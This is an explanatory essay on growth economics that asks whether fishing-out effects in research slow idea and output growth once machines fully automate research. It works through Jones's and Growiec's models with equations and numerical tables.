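# Fishing-out effects in research and development under full automation: do they slow AI-driven growth?

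## What are fishing-out effects, and what does full automation of research mean?

In the economics of innovation, a fishing-out effect is a fall in research productivity caused by the success of earlier research. The name comes from comparing ideas to fish in a pond. In *Growth and Ideas*, Jones (2004) imagined a pond stocked with only 100 fish, where each catch may make the next one harder. He suggested that researchers may likewise find the most obvious ideas first and then have more and more trouble finding the next.

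Economists care about fishing-out effects because ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at once. A second factory needs its own workers and machines, but it can build a computer chip from the design that the first factory already uses. Income per person therefore depends on the world's total stock of ideas, and its long-run growth depends on how fast researchers add to that stock. If past discoveries make new ones harder, growth may slow. How much it slows depends on how fast research effort can grow, and machines might change that rate.

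### The idea production function

An idea production function is an equation for the number of new ideas per unit of time. The version in general use descends from Jones's *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995):

dA/dt = δ·A^φ·E^λ

Imagine a research field with a single aim, batteries that hold more energy per kilogram. A is the stock of useful knowledge, measured here by the energy that a kilogram of the best battery holds, on a scale where today's battery scores 100. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the number of points that researchers add per year. E is research effort, say 1,000 researchers. The constant δ converts effort into ideas and absorbs whatever else makes the field easy or difficult. If δ is 0.002, λ is 1 and φ is 0, then A^φ equals 1 and the field gains 0.002 × 1,000 = 2 points a year, which is growth of 2 per cent from today's level.

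The parallelisation exponent, λ, determines how much faster a field progresses when more people work at the same time. If the field doubles its staff to 2,000 and λ is 1, it gains 4 points a year. If λ is 0.5, it gains only 2.8, because doubling the staff multiplies the yearly gain by the square root of two. Jones expects λ to be below one because researchers duplicate each other's work. For example, if two teams test the same electrolyte in the same month, the field learns only one thing. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, cite a pooled analysis of earlier estimates that found fairly strong diminishing returns of this sort.

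Most of what follows depends on φ, the spillover exponent, which describes how the existing stock of ideas affects new discovery when research effort stays fixed. When φ is above zero, past ideas such as better microscopes and theories make each researcher more productive, which economists call standing on shoulders. When φ is zero, 1,000 researchers add the same number of points each year whatever their predecessors achieved. When φ is below zero, every advance reduces the number of points the same researchers can add, which is the fishing-out case. Because φ measures a net effect, it can be negative even in a field whose instruments improve every year, if the easy discoveries run out faster than the instruments improve.

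Now suppose the battery's score rises to 200 while the staff stays at 1,000. In the table, λ is always 1, and δ is set so that in every case the score starts at 100 and initially rises by 2 points a year.

| φ | Points added per year at a score of 200 | Growth rate at a score of 200 | Researchers needed to restore 2 per cent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2% | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 1.4% | 1,414 |
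| 0 | 2 | 1% | 2,000 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.5% | 4,000 |
| −2 | 0.5 | 0.25% | 8,000 |

### Fishing-out and ideas getting harder to find

In the row for φ = 0.5, there is no fishing-out. Past ideas make each researcher more productive, so the field adds 2.8 points a year instead of 2. But its growth rate falls from 2 per cent to 1.4 per cent, because 2.8 points is a smaller fraction of 200 than 2 points is of 100. The field would need 414 extra researchers to keep growing at 2 per cent.

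Economists have a phrase for the falling growth rate: ideas are getting harder to find. To see where it applies, divide both sides of the equation by A, which gives the growth rate of ideas, g_A:

g_A = δ·E^λ·A^(−β), with β = 1 − φ

β is the difficulty exponent. It measures how fast the growth rate obtained from constant effort falls as the idea stock rises. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, admits to going back and forth between the two ways of writing the equation, and defines "harder to find" as β above zero, which is the same as φ below one. Fishing-out requires φ below zero, and so β above one. Every value of φ between zero and one satisfies the weaker condition and fails the stronger.

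The two claims are easy to confuse, partly because writers count ideas differently. Much of growth theory defines an idea as an improvement of a fixed percentage, so a falling growth rate means fewer ideas. If an idea is instead an improvement of a fixed number of points, the same field may be producing more ideas every year. Growiec (2023), in *Industry 4.0?*, uses the stronger condition, writing that ideas are getting harder to find when his spillover exponent is below zero. Evidence that an industry needs ever more researchers to sustain steady growth therefore establishes only the weaker claim. Whether fishing-out also occurs depends on the size of β. Jones's rough figure for the whole American economy, about 3, is well inside the fishing-out range, while his figure for computer chips, about 0.2, is well outside it.

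The sign of φ also depends on how progress is measured. Engineers can describe progress in chips by the number of transistors along a millimetre or in a square millimetre, and the second number is the square of the first. If φ is −1 on the first measure, so that each doubling of the count halves the yearly gain, then φ is zero on the second, for the same laboratories and discoveries. Erdil and colleagues note more generally that it may be unclear whether a given series of efficiency data, its logarithm or its exponential is the right choice for A. The weaker claim still holds when the measure changes from length to area, since β falls from 2 to 1 but stays positive. Fishing-out proper requires a measure of A fixed in advance. The natural choice is one tied to A's role in production, where doubling A doubles the useful work that given inputs perform.

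The returns to research effort, r = λ/β, combine the two exponents and give the percentage by which the idea stock eventually rises when cumulative research effort rises by one per cent. In the battery field with λ at 1, r is 2 when φ is 0.5, 1 when φ is zero, and 0.5 when φ is −1. With no duplication, then, fishing-out and an r below one are the same condition. But duplication can also push r below one. With λ at 0.5 and φ at 0.2, r is about 0.6 although past ideas still help, so low returns to research do not prove that fishing-out is occurring.

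### Why human research ties growth to population

The models that brought ideas to the centre of growth theory in the early 1990s, including Paul Romer's 1990 model, set φ to exactly one. Each researcher then adds a fixed percentage to the idea stock, however large it is, and a constant research staff produces constant exponential growth. But Jones (1998), in *Growth*, pointed out that with a growing population, the growth rate of income would itself grow exponentially. Research expanded greatly in the twentieth century without any such acceleration. Jones's 1995 article started from this mismatch and proposed a modified version of Romer's model that fits the record. In the papers that followed, Jones wrote the modification as φ below one.

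What follows for long-run growth takes only a few lines. Let the research workforce grow at a constant rate n, for example 1 per cent a year. In the equation for g_A, every 1 per cent increase in effort raises the growth rate of ideas by λ per cent, and every 1 per cent increase in the idea stock lowers it by 1 − φ per cent. The growth rate of g_A is therefore

λn − (1 − φ)·g_A

If ideas are growing fast, the second term outweighs the first and their growth slows. If they are growing slowly, the first term wins and growth picks up. It settles where the two terms cancel:

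g_A = λn/(1 − φ)

This is also r times n. If λ is 1 and n is 1 per cent, ideas grow in the long run at 2 per cent a year when φ is 0.5, 1 per cent when φ is zero, 0.5 per cent when φ is −1 and a third of a per cent when φ is −2. Fishing-out lowers the growth rate, but even when it is severe, ideas still grow exponentially as long as the workforce keeps expanding.

Without that expansion, n is zero and the formula gives a long-run growth rate of zero for every φ below one. Discovery continues, but each doubling of the idea stock takes longer than the one before. With φ at zero, a constant staff of 1,000 battery researchers needs 50 years to double the score from 100 to 200, then 100 years for the next doubling and 200 for the one after. With φ at −1, the same doublings take 75, 300 and 1,200 years.

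Human researchers come from the human population, which links n to demography. A country can move a larger share of its people into research, which raises the level of knowledge and speeds growth for a while. But that share cannot exceed 100 per cent, so in the long run the number of researchers grows only as fast as the population. Education is limited in the same way. Jones works through a case in which each year of schooling makes a researcher 5 per cent more productive. Twenty years of schooling produce a better researcher than none, but the next generation, also with twenty years, is no better than the last. These temporary sources of growth can still last a long time. By Jones's accounting, population growth explains only about a fifth of American growth since 1950, and most of the rest came from more schooling, a rising share of research in the economy and a better match between people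 and jobs. He is concerned that these sources eventually run out.

William Nordhaus derived the link between growth and population in 1969 and called it a "peculiar result", as Jones recounts in his 2004 survey. Jones also cautions that ideas cross borders, so the relevant population is that of all the countries that contribute to research. Taiwan's growth, for example, depends partly on discoveries made elsewhere.

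Some growth theorists reject the premise that research gets harder as it advances. In their models, a larger population develops a wider range of products, and research effort per product stays the same. Each product then improves at a constant exponential rate, so overall growth can stay steady as the number of researchers rises, even if research gets no harder. Studies of single products have found that sustained improvement takes more and more research, but this does not quite refute the rival models, because firms might abandon a product line once it becomes too difficult and start a new one. The economist Philip Trammell reviews the dispute in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*. He guesses that rising difficulty explains most, but not all, of the long decline in progress per unit of research effort. He also worries that forecasters of AI's effects have relied too exclusively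 on Jones's approach, partly because of who happened to become interested in the subject. But almost all of the rival models imply that an economy could produce unlimited output in very little time by quickly shrinking its range of products, which he finds implausible. The usual equation is a reasonable starting point, though it is not the only option.

### Research by machines

In Jones's account, growth depends on population because only people do research. Machines that could do research would remove that dependence, and Growiec's terms are useful for describing how. He reasons that all production needs a physical action, performed by hardware, and information that directs the action, supplied by software. People contribute to hardware with their muscles and to software with their thinking. Growiec calls it mechanisation when a machine replaces muscle, as an excavator does, and automation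 when a machine replaces thinking, as a spreadsheet program does with an office clerk's arithmetic. As machines come to vastly outnumber people, human muscle becomes a negligible part of hardware, so the symbol K can stand for physical machines alone, including computers and robots. The idea stock A is then the quality of the software that those machines run.

Full automation is the case in which machines can perform every essential task, physical and cognitive, in research as well as in production. If machines can design a clinical trial, recruit for it and analyse the data, but only a person can judge whether the result makes sense, the laboratory's output is limited by the hours people spend judging, however many machines it buys. Growiec treats this as partial automation, and in his model human thinking remains the bottleneck. Under full automation, people may still do research, but research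 can proceed without them. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, define artificial general intelligence as the ability of AI systems to perform all cognitive tasks at least as well as a skilled human. Such systems would cover the cognitive tasks in research, but full automation also requires machines that can do the physical ones, such as handling laboratory samples.

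Full automation changes E in the equation. A laboratory that wants to double its human staff has to recruit from a population that grows slowly, and raising and training an additional researcher takes two decades or more. To double a staff of machines, the laboratory buys a second set of computers and copies the program onto them at almost no cost. The number of running copies therefore grows in step with the hardware. Because hardware is manufactured, its growth rate, g, depends on how much of its output an economy reinvests in machines and how quickly the old ones wear out. This rate replaces n as the rate that drives research effort, and human biology does not limit it to 1 or 2 per cent a year.

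Trammell and Korinek write that capital can then "self-replicate", because machines build machines, and "self-improve", because machines also produce the knowledge that makes machines better. Self-improvement raises research effort further, since better software gets more research out of each computer. Growiec includes this gain in his own spillover exponent, φₛ, and finds that when φₛ is zero or negative, ideas grow at the rate g/(1 − φₛ).

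However, the definition of full automation does not imply that fishing-out effects end. If every discovery still makes the next one harder, how fast do ideas, hardware and total output grow once machines do all the research?

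## How much slower do ideas grow than hardware when machines do all the research?

In Growiec's model, fishing-out slows the growth of ideas by a fixed proportion. If hardware grows at 25 per cent a year and φₛ is −1, ideas grow at half that rate, 12.5 per cent. If φₛ is −2, they grow at a third of the hardware rate. Growth in ideas continues because the number of machines doing research keeps rising with the hardware, whereas with a fixed number of human researchers it would fade towards zero. *Industry 4.0?* gives the result in a single line, with a footnote on the type of differential equation used to prove it. The full derivation is short and shows which assumptions the result needs.

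### The model

Under full automation, and without its constants, the model consists of three equations:

dA/dt = Φ(K, A^φₛ·K) − ω·A

Y = F(K, A·K)

dK/dt = s·Y − μ·K

The equation for dK/dt describes how hardware grows. Y is the economy's output, s is the share of output that goes into new machines, and μ is the fraction of existing machines that wears out each year.

The equation for Y describes production, which needs both hardware and software. The amount of software is A·K, because A is the quality of the program and every machine can run its own copy. A factory with 100 robots and a program of quality 1 has 100 units of software. If it buys 100 more robots and copies the program onto them, it has 200 units. If engineers then make the program twice as good, the factory has 400.

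The equation for dA/dt describes research. Laboratories use hardware to handle samples and run tests, and software to plan the tests and interpret them. The functions F and Φ combine hardware and software in production and research, respectively. Doubling both inputs doubles the output of each function. The last term, ω·A, is the knowledge that society loses each year.

Growiec's complete equations also include human muscle and thinking, but he holds the population constant, so under full automation both become negligible as machines multiply. He fixes the share of machines doing research and does not consider whether there would be reason to change it.

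The spillover exponent, φₛ, appears only in the research equation. If it were 1, a better program would help research exactly as much as it helps production. A value below 1 means harder problems cancel at least some of the gain. Suppose the program becomes twice as good. With φₛ at 0.5, the same computers do about 1.4 times as much useful research thinking. With φₛ at zero, they do no more than before, because the problems have become twice as demanding. With φₛ at −1, they do half as much, because the problems have become four times as demanding. Fishing-out in Growiec's sense therefore requires problems to get harder faster than the software gets better.

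### Why software becomes the bottleneck

Growiec assumes that hardware and software complement each other. A robot needs instructions to discover anything, and a planned experiment yields no results until a machine carries it out. When one input is scarce, adding more of the other helps little.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 robots and just enough software to keep them all busy. Some years later, its hardware has quadrupled and its program is twice as good. It now has 400 robots and runs four times as many copies of the program. But if φₛ is −1, each copy can plan only half as many useful experiments as before, so together they can keep 200 robots busy while the other 200 stand idle. The laboratory would make more discoveries if it spent less on robots and more on computers. But even if it spent almost everything on computers, its research would still grow only as fast as A^φₛ·K.

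The idle share rises with A because the ratio of research software to hardware is A^φₛ, which falls towards zero whenever φₛ is negative. Software still limits research when robots and instructions are paired less strictly than in this example, as long as the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input can replace the other, is below one. Extra hardware can then make up for missing software only to a limited extent.

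The algebra uses the assumption that doubling both inputs doubles the result, which makes it possible to move a common factor outside the brackets:

Φ(K, A^φₛ·K) = A^φₛ·K · Φ(A^(−φₛ), 1)

With φₛ below zero, A^(−φₛ) grows without limit. It represents the hardware available per unit of research software. Because hardware can replace software only to a limited extent, Φ(A^(−φₛ), 1) rises towards a ceiling. If c stands for that ceiling, the research equation approaches

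dA/dt = c·A^φₛ·K − ω·A

From here on, hardware raises research output only by running more copies of the program.

### Solving for the growth rate of ideas

The growth rate of A depends on how fast the stock of hardware, K, grows. In production, A·K grows faster than K, so hardware is the scarce input. Output ends up proportional to hardware, which then grows at a constant rate g. After t years, K is K₀·e^(gt), where K₀ is the starting stock.

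The research equation is awkward because A appears in it both on its own and raised to a power. Defining a new variable removes the difficulty:

u = A^(1−φₛ)

By the chain rule, du/dt equals (1 − φₛ)·A^(−φₛ)·dA/dt. Inserting the research equation for dA/dt gives

du/dt = (1 − φₛ)·c·K − (1 − φₛ)·ω·u

The power of A no longer appears, so without decay each machine adds the same amount to u every year, however much the economy already knows. If φₛ is −1, for example, u is the square of A. Raising A from 1 to 2 then adds 3 to u, and raising it from 2 to 3 adds 5, so the second improvement takes five-thirds as much machine time.

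The equation for u has a standard solution. Writing u₀ for its starting value:

u(t) = B·e^(gt) + (u₀ − B)·e^(−(1−φₛ)ωt)

where B = (1 − φₛ)·c·K₀ / (g + (1 − φₛ)·ω)

The part with B·e^(gt) grows at the rate g. The rest shrinks if knowledge decays and stays constant if it does not, so in either case it eventually becomes negligible. In the long run u therefore grows at the same rate as hardware. Since A is u raised to the power 1/(1 − φₛ), the growth rate of ideas is

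g_A = g/(1 − φₛ)

This is the earlier formula for human researchers, λn/(1 − φ), with λ set to 1, workforce growth n replaced by hardware growth, and φ replaced by φₛ.

The table applies the formula to hardware growth of 25 per cent a year. The last column is for 100-fold growth in hardware, which takes about 18 years at that rate.

| φₛ | Growth rate of ideas | Years for ideas to double | Rise in ideas while hardware grows 100-fold |
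|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 2.8 | 100-fold |
| −0.5 | 16.7% | 4.2 | 22-fold |
| −1 | 12.5% | 5.5 | 10-fold |
| −2 | 8.3% | 8.3 | 4.6-fold |
| −5 | 4.2% | 16.6 | 2.2-fold |

These rates compound continuously, so a rate of 25 per cent raises a stock by 28 per cent over a year. The differences in growth rate between the rows look moderate, but their effects become very large over time. By the time hardware has grown 100-fold, ideas have improved ten times as much in an economy with φₛ at −0.5 as in one with φₛ at −5.

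The figure of 25 per cent comes from the history of computing. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) expect machines to accumulate after full automation at about the pace of Moore's Law, the long-running exponential growth in the power of computer chips. They put that pace at 20 to 30 per cent a year and assume that energy supply and similar constraints will not slow the accumulation.

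Other measures of hardware give very different growth rates. Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and software*, cite an estimate that the world's general-purpose computing capacity has grown by 58 per cent a year since the 1980s. But they also calculate that all American hardware, which includes buildings, vehicles and human muscle, grew by 1.8 per cent a year between 1968 and 2019. The table therefore applies to an economy that can expand its whole stock of machines about as fast as it has expanded its computing power. A different g changes every growth rate in the table by the same proportion. With φₛ at −1, ideas would grow at 29 per cent a year if hardware grew at 58 per cent, and at 0.9 per cent if hardware grew at 1.8 per cent.

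### Which software lags behind hardware

Growiec writes that under fishing-out "the software input to R&D will be growing systematically slower than hardware". This is true only of software as laboratories use it, not of software in general.

In the earlier laboratory example, where φₛ is −1, ideas double when the whole economy's hardware quadruples. The software available to research, A^φₛ·K, also doubles, because there are four times as many copies and each accomplishes half as much. But the software available to production, A·K, rises eightfold, because factories run four times as many copies of a program that is twice as good. Production gets the full benefit of the better program because its work, such as planning delivery routes, does not get harder as knowledge advances.

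As growth rates, with g at 25 per cent:

| Quantity | Growth rate at φₛ = −1 |
|---|---|
| Hardware, K | 25% |
| Ideas, A | 12.5% |
| Software in research, A^φₛ·K | 12.5% |
| Software in production, A·K | 37.5% |

Ideas and research software grow at the same rate for every negative φₛ, because the number of new ideas per year is proportional to research software and, for steady growth, must rise as fast as the stock of ideas. Production software always grows faster than hardware, because its growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of hardware and ideas. Even when φₛ is −5, production software grows at about 29 per cent.

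### Knowledge decay

Most growth models treat ideas as permanent. Growiec adds the decay rate, ω, partly because societies have lost scientific knowledge before, for example after the fall of Rome. New findings can also make old knowledge obsolete, and as knowledge accumulates, what people need may become harder to find. He thinks the rate is probably very small today, and has perhaps been close to zero since printed books became common, because writing, printing and digital storage have each made knowledge more durable.

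The solution above shows why decay does not change the long-run growth rate, g/(1 − φₛ). In the part of u that grows with hardware, ω appears only in B, which sets the level of ideas but not their growth rate.

Suppose g is 25 per cent and φₛ is −1. If society loses 1 per cent of its knowledge each year, the formula for B implies that the idea stock eventually settles about 4 per cent below the path it would follow without decay, so the economy reaches each level of knowledge about four months later. If society loses 5 per cent a year, which seems very high for an age of digital storage, the idea stock is about 15 per cent lower and the delay is about 16 months. In both cases ideas grow at 12.5 per cent a year.

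These losses are small partly because, in the model, forgetting ideas makes discovery easier, so machines soon replace some of the lost knowledge. This assumption makes sense for a lost technique that someone can find again, but less sense for obsolete knowledge, since a disproved theory does not become a fresh discovery. The growth rate does not depend on the assumption, however. If the difficulty of research instead depended on everything that machines have ever discovered, total discoveries would grow at 12.5 per cent a year. A yearly loss of 5 per cent would leave the surviving stock about 29 per cent below that total, but this percentage would stay constant, so the surviving stock would also grow at 12.5 per cent.

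Decay does little harm here because research effort grows exponentially. Growiec finds that the same kind of decay eventually stops growth if human thinking remains the bottleneck and φₛ is below one.

### Why the formula stops at zero

The formula g/(1 − φₛ) holds only when φₛ is zero or negative. In Growiec's model, ideas grow at g for every positive φₛ. If the formula also held at 0.5, ideas would grow at 50 per cent a year, twice as fast as hardware, and their growth rate would rise without limit as φₛ approached 1.

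The difference comes from the scarce input. Let the laboratory quadruple its hardware again, this time with φₛ at 0.5, and suppose that ideas also quadruple. Each copy of the program now does twice as much useful research thinking, so four times as many copies can plan experiments for 800 robots. But the laboratory has only 400. Better programs produce a longer queue of experiments and no extra results, so hardware limits research, and the equation approaches

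dA/dt = b·K − ω·A

where b is a constant. The spillover exponent has dropped out. The number of new ideas per year rises with hardware, and so does the idea stock.

When φₛ is exactly zero, research software and hardware grow at the same rate, so neither becomes relatively scarcer. Ideas then grow at g, which is also what g/(1 − φₛ) gives, so the growth rate does not jump at zero. Lowering φₛ from zero to −1 halves the growth rate of ideas, but raising it from zero to 1 leaves the rate unchanged. On this account, if an economy avoids fishing-out, ideas do not grow any faster in the long run when existing knowledge is especially helpful to new research.

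This lopsidedness follows from Growiec's choice to apply spillovers to software alone. In most earlier models, including Jones's, the spillover term multiplies all research output, as if knowledge improved hardware and software alike. Growiec also uses that form in the slides for *Hardware, Software, and the Future of Economic Growth* (2025), where he considers only exponents between zero and one. If hardware limits research and a spillover term with an exponent of 0.5 multiplies all research output, ideas do grow at 50 per cent a year.

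*Industry 4.0?* attaches the exponent to software because letting knowledge multiply the whole of research output would contradict the laws of thermodynamics. As knowledge grew without limit, the same machines would eventually perform unlimited physical action with the same energy.

That is a good argument against unlimited improvements in hardware, but it does not rule out experiments needing more and more hardware as a field advances. Particle physicists, for example, have needed larger and larger accelerators to look for new particles. Growiec's version assumes that harder problems require more thinking but no more equipment per experiment. Suppose instead that each doubling of the idea stock quadrupled the equipment an experiment needed, an exponent of −2 on hardware. With φₛ still at −1, equipment would then be scarcer than software. Research output would grow in line with A^(−2)·K,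 and ideas would grow at a third of g instead of half. The requirement that rises faster determines how fast ideas grow, so rising equipment needs could make ideas lag further behind hardware than φₛ alone suggests.

### How long the slowdown takes

The long-run rate may be a poor guide to the first years after full automation, when ideas may be growing much faster or much more slowly. Without decay, the growth rate of g_A is

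g − (1 − φₛ)·g_A

With g at 25 per cent and φₛ at −1, the growth rate of ideas stays constant when it is 12.5 per cent a year. If it starts at 100 per cent, its proportional rate of change is −175 per cent a year, so it falls very quickly. If it starts at 2 per cent, its rate of change is 21 per cent a year, so it rises more gradually.

Both starting points have some basis. Growiec and his colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power language models need to reach a given level of performance has halved about every eight months since 2012. That corresponds to software quality growing by about 100 per cent a year. A rate of 2 per cent is closer to the historical growth of technology in the whole economy, which they set at 1.5 per cent for the United States.

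The figures below come from solving Growiec's equation without decay, with hardware growing at 25 per cent throughout. Growiec does not calculate these paths. The columns for φₛ at zero show what would happen without fishing-out.

| Years after full automation | Start at 100%, φₛ = 0 | Start at 100%, φₛ = −1 | Start at 2%, φₛ = 0 | Start at 2%, φₛ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 2% | 2% |
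| 1 | 60% | 39% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 35% | 18% | 4.8% | 4.3% |
| 10 | 27% | 13% | 12.9% | 8.7% |
| 20 | 25% | 13% | 23.2% | 12.1% |

When ideas start out growing at 100 per cent a year, most of the slowdown comes within four years, and only part of it is due to fishing-out. Even with φₛ at zero, the growth of ideas falls to 60 per cent after one year, because hardware growth of 25 per cent cannot sustain a doubling of software quality every eight months. The recent pace of progress in language models relied on much faster growth in computing power. The amount used to train these models doubled about every six months, according to figures that Growiec and colleagues cite. Growiec and Prettner do not expect machines in the wider economy to multiply that fast.

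The early burst of growth still leaves a lasting gain. In the economy where idea growth starts at 100 per cent and φₛ is −1, ideas reach about 9.5 times their initial level after ten years. If they had grown at 12.5 per cent from the beginning, they would have reached only about 3.5 times that level.

When ideas start out growing at 2 per cent, fishing-out makes little difference at first. After four years they are growing at 4.3 per cent with it and 4.8 per cent without it. In both cases growth has more than doubled since full automation, because hardware is expanding much faster than problems are getting harder. The gap becomes large only after the stock of ideas has grown enough to make new ones much harder to find. Someone who saw only the first few years could easily conclude, wrongly, that fishing-out had stopped.

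All of these paths assume that software is already the only limit on research when φₛ is −1. How soon that becomes true depends on how readily hardware can replace software. Growiec and colleagues use an elasticity of substitution of 0.83 for the American economy, slightly below one. They chose it and the model's other parameters to make the model roughly reproduce average economic growth, labour's share of income and the pay gap between cognitive and manual work, rather than estimating it directly. The figure also describes production, not research.

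If research nevertheless had the same parameters, a 1 per cent rise in research software would at first raise the number of discoveries by only about 0.56 per cent. With φₛ at −1, this lowers the drag from fishing-out, and ideas could grow at 25/(1 + 0.56), or about 16 per cent a year. The 0.56 would rise slowly towards 1 as research software became scarcer. After roughly three decades, when ideas had improved 100-fold, it would be about 0.76, and ideas would still be growing at about 14 per cent a year. For a generation or more, the long-run rate of 12.5 per cent could therefore overstate how much fishing-out slows the growth of ideas.

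With an elasticity of exactly one, ideas would keep growing at 16 per cent for ever, even though research would still need both hardware and software. So the physical argument that research needs both inputs is not enough to establish Growiec's formula, which also requires that neither input can replace the other beyond a limit. Growiec cites his study with McAdam and Mućk, which found an elasticity below one between capital and labour in American research. This is indirect support at best, because a laboratory's computers count as capital but supply both hardware and software.

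## Does slower growth of ideas slow the whole economy?

In Growiec's model, fishing-out slows an automated economy only temporarily. Output eventually grows as fast as hardware, whether φₛ is 0.5, −1 or −5. This result depends on hardware and software being complements and on ideas improving only software. If either assumption fails, growth becomes explosive, however severe the fishing-out. Fishing-out holds back the whole economy if people still have to do part of the thinking, and it may do so if natural resources are scarce.

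### Growth from machines alone

Today, an economy cannot keep growing just by adding machines. A haulage firm with 100 drivers gains little from its 101st lorry, because nobody is free to drive it. Trammell and Korinek show that when machines and workers are complements, growth in output per person fades to zero unless technology makes the workers more productive. But if lorries drive themselves, the 101st carries as much freight as the first. Output is then proportional to the number of machines, and an economy that reinvests a constant share of its output grows at a constant rate, even without population growth or new ideas.

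For a fully automated economy, *Industry 4.0?* gives the long-run growth rate as

g = s·α·a_K − μ

As before, s is the reinvested share of output and μ is the rate at which machines wear out. α is the amount of hardware each machine supplies, which is 1 if hardware is counted in machines. a_K is the yearly output of one unit of hardware that has all the software it can use. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 and could produce goods worth $150,000 a year with all the software it can use, so a_K is 1.5. If the economy reinvests 20 per cent of its output and 5 per cent of its robots wear out each year, hardware grows at 0.2 × 1.5 − 0.05, or 25 per cent a year.

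Neither φₛ nor the decay rate of knowledge appears in this formula, because output per machine, F(1, A), depends only on software quality, A, and has a ceiling, a_K. A better program helps a warehouse robot choose shorter routes and drop fewer boxes, but the robot's arm can still lift only so many boxes an hour. Fishing-out makes A grow more slowly, but A still grows without limit, so output per machine still approaches the ceiling. Once it is close, hardware is the scarce input, and faster discovery would add almost nothing.

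### A lower level of output, but the same growth rate

Growiec writes that under fishing-out, software research makes a "negative contribution to growth", and that this drag is bounded and eventually falls to zero. The wording is a little misleading, because in his equations better software never reduces output. Growth is only slower than in an economy whose ideas grow faster. The drag is bounded because, at worst, slow discovery leaves output per machine at its current level instead of raising it to the ceiling. It fades as output per machine approaches that ceiling.

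Take the robot economy above and let the elasticity of substitution between hardware and software be 0.5. Suppose that on the first day of full automation, each robot produces half of what it could with perfect software. Hardware then starts out growing at 10 per cent a year, and its growth rate rises towards 25 per cent. To keep the arithmetic simple, let ideas grow at their long-run rate, g/(1 − φₛ), from the start. Output then grows at these rates:

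| Years after full automation | φₛ = 0 | φₛ = −1 | φₛ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.5% | 16.3% | 14.2% |
| 5 | 23.9% | 18.9% | 16.4% |
| 10 | 24.6% | 21.1% | 18.4% |
| 20 | 25.0% | 23.7% | 21.6% |
| 40 | 25.0% | 24.9% | 24.3% |

After 40 years the growth rates are almost equal, but output is permanently lower where φₛ is negative. It is about 56 per cent lower with φₛ at −1 than with φₛ at zero, and about 81 per cent lower with φₛ at −2. In an economy that grows at 25 per cent a year, these losses amount to delays of only 3.3 and 6.7 years.

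Growiec concludes that knowledge spillovers become "essentially irrelevant" under full automation. This holds for the long-run growth rate in his model, but less so for the first decades, when fishing-out can reduce growth by several percentage points.

How long the drag lasts depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 100-fold improvement in ideas brings output per machine to 99 per cent of its ceiling. With the 0.83 that Growiec and colleagues use, and with hardware and software equally important at first, the same improvement raises output per machine about sixfold, against a ceiling of about 30 times the starting level. At 12.5 per cent a year, ideas take 37 years to improve 100-fold, and with the higher elasticity the economy would even then be far from the point where faster discovery no longer matters.

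### What happens if hardware has no ceiling

The ceiling disappears if the elasticity of substitution is exactly one. Production then takes the form

Y = K^a·(A·K)^(1−a) = K·A^(1−a)

where a is the percentage by which output rises when hardware alone rises by 1 per cent. If a is 0.5, a 100-fold improvement in ideas raises output per machine tenfold, and a 10,000-fold improvement raises it 100-fold. Hardware grows at the rate s·A^(1−a) − μ, which has no upper limit. A keeps rising for every finite φₛ, so the growth rate of hardware keeps rising too, and growth is explosive. Fishing-out delays the acceleration without preventing it.

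An elasticity of one is hard to believe in the very long run, because it implies that one warehouse robot with a good enough program could deliver any number of parcels. Growiec and colleagues expect that producers can substitute only a little, sometimes using more resources and less efficient instructions to get the same result. A ceiling on output per machine is therefore plausible, but if it is very high, growth may keep accelerating for decades before settling down.

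### What happens if ideas also improve hardware

The other assumption behind Growiec's result is that ideas have no direct effect on hardware. Suppose instead that each new idea makes the machines themselves more productive, so that output is A·K. Leaving out wear, and measuring research effort by the number of machines, the model becomes

dK/dt = s·A·K

dA/dt = A^φ·K

Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and K from the right-hand side:

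dK/dA = s·A^(1−φ)

Integrating gives K = s·A^(2−φ)/(2−φ), plus a constant that becomes negligible as A grows. Putting this back into the research equation gives

dA/dt = s·A²/(2−φ)

The exponent on A is now 2, whatever φ is. A quantity whose yearly increase is proportional to its own square reaches infinity at a finite date. If T is that date, the solution is

A = (2−φ) / (s·(T−t))

and K grows in proportion to (T−t)^−(2−φ). The growth rate of hardware, s·A, is (2−φ)/(T−t), which rises without limit as t approaches T.

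If φ is −1, each machine makes half as many discoveries a year every time the stock of ideas doubles. But in the model, the economy has eight times as many machines by then, so it makes four times as many discoveries a year. Since the stock of ideas is only twice as large, its growth rate has doubled.

Suppose hardware initially grows at 5 per cent a year, and hardware and ideas already grow in the proportions that the solution implies. Ideas then take 30 years to double, 15 years to double again and 7.5 years to double a third time. Over those three doublings, the growth rate of hardware rises from 5 per cent to 10, 20 and then 40 per cent. In the model, both hardware and ideas become infinite after 60 years. The table shows how fishing-out changes that date. The middle column is for an economy in which ideas improve only software, but the elasticity of substitution is one, a is 0.5 and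 software limits research. The exponent for that column is φₛ.

| Spillover exponent | Years to infinity: ideas improve software, elasticity of one | Years to infinity: ideas improve hardware too |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 |
| −1 | 100 | 60 |
| −2 | 140 | 80 |
| −5 | 260 | 140 |

Accounting for wear on machines slows the acceleration at first, but growth still becomes explosive if the economy initially builds machines faster than they wear out.

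Growiec and Prettner note that a strict singularity of this kind, with infinite output, is physically impossible. The equations are useful for describing growth before physical limits constrain it. They show that growth can accelerate despite fishing-out if ideas speed up the building of the machines that do the research.

### The physical objection

The thermodynamic argument for attaching spillovers to software alone also implies that hardware cannot improve without limit. Growiec and colleagues extend this argument to computation. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, so no discovery can make computers perform unlimited calculations with a fixed supply of power. Growiec and colleagues let software improve forever because the number of useful programs and designs has no comparable limit.

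Unlike most people, they also count improvements in machines as additional hardware. Examples are a new lorry that carries a bigger load on the same fuel, or a new chip that performs more calculations with the same electricity. On this definition, an economy that replaces an old chip with one twice as powerful has increased K.

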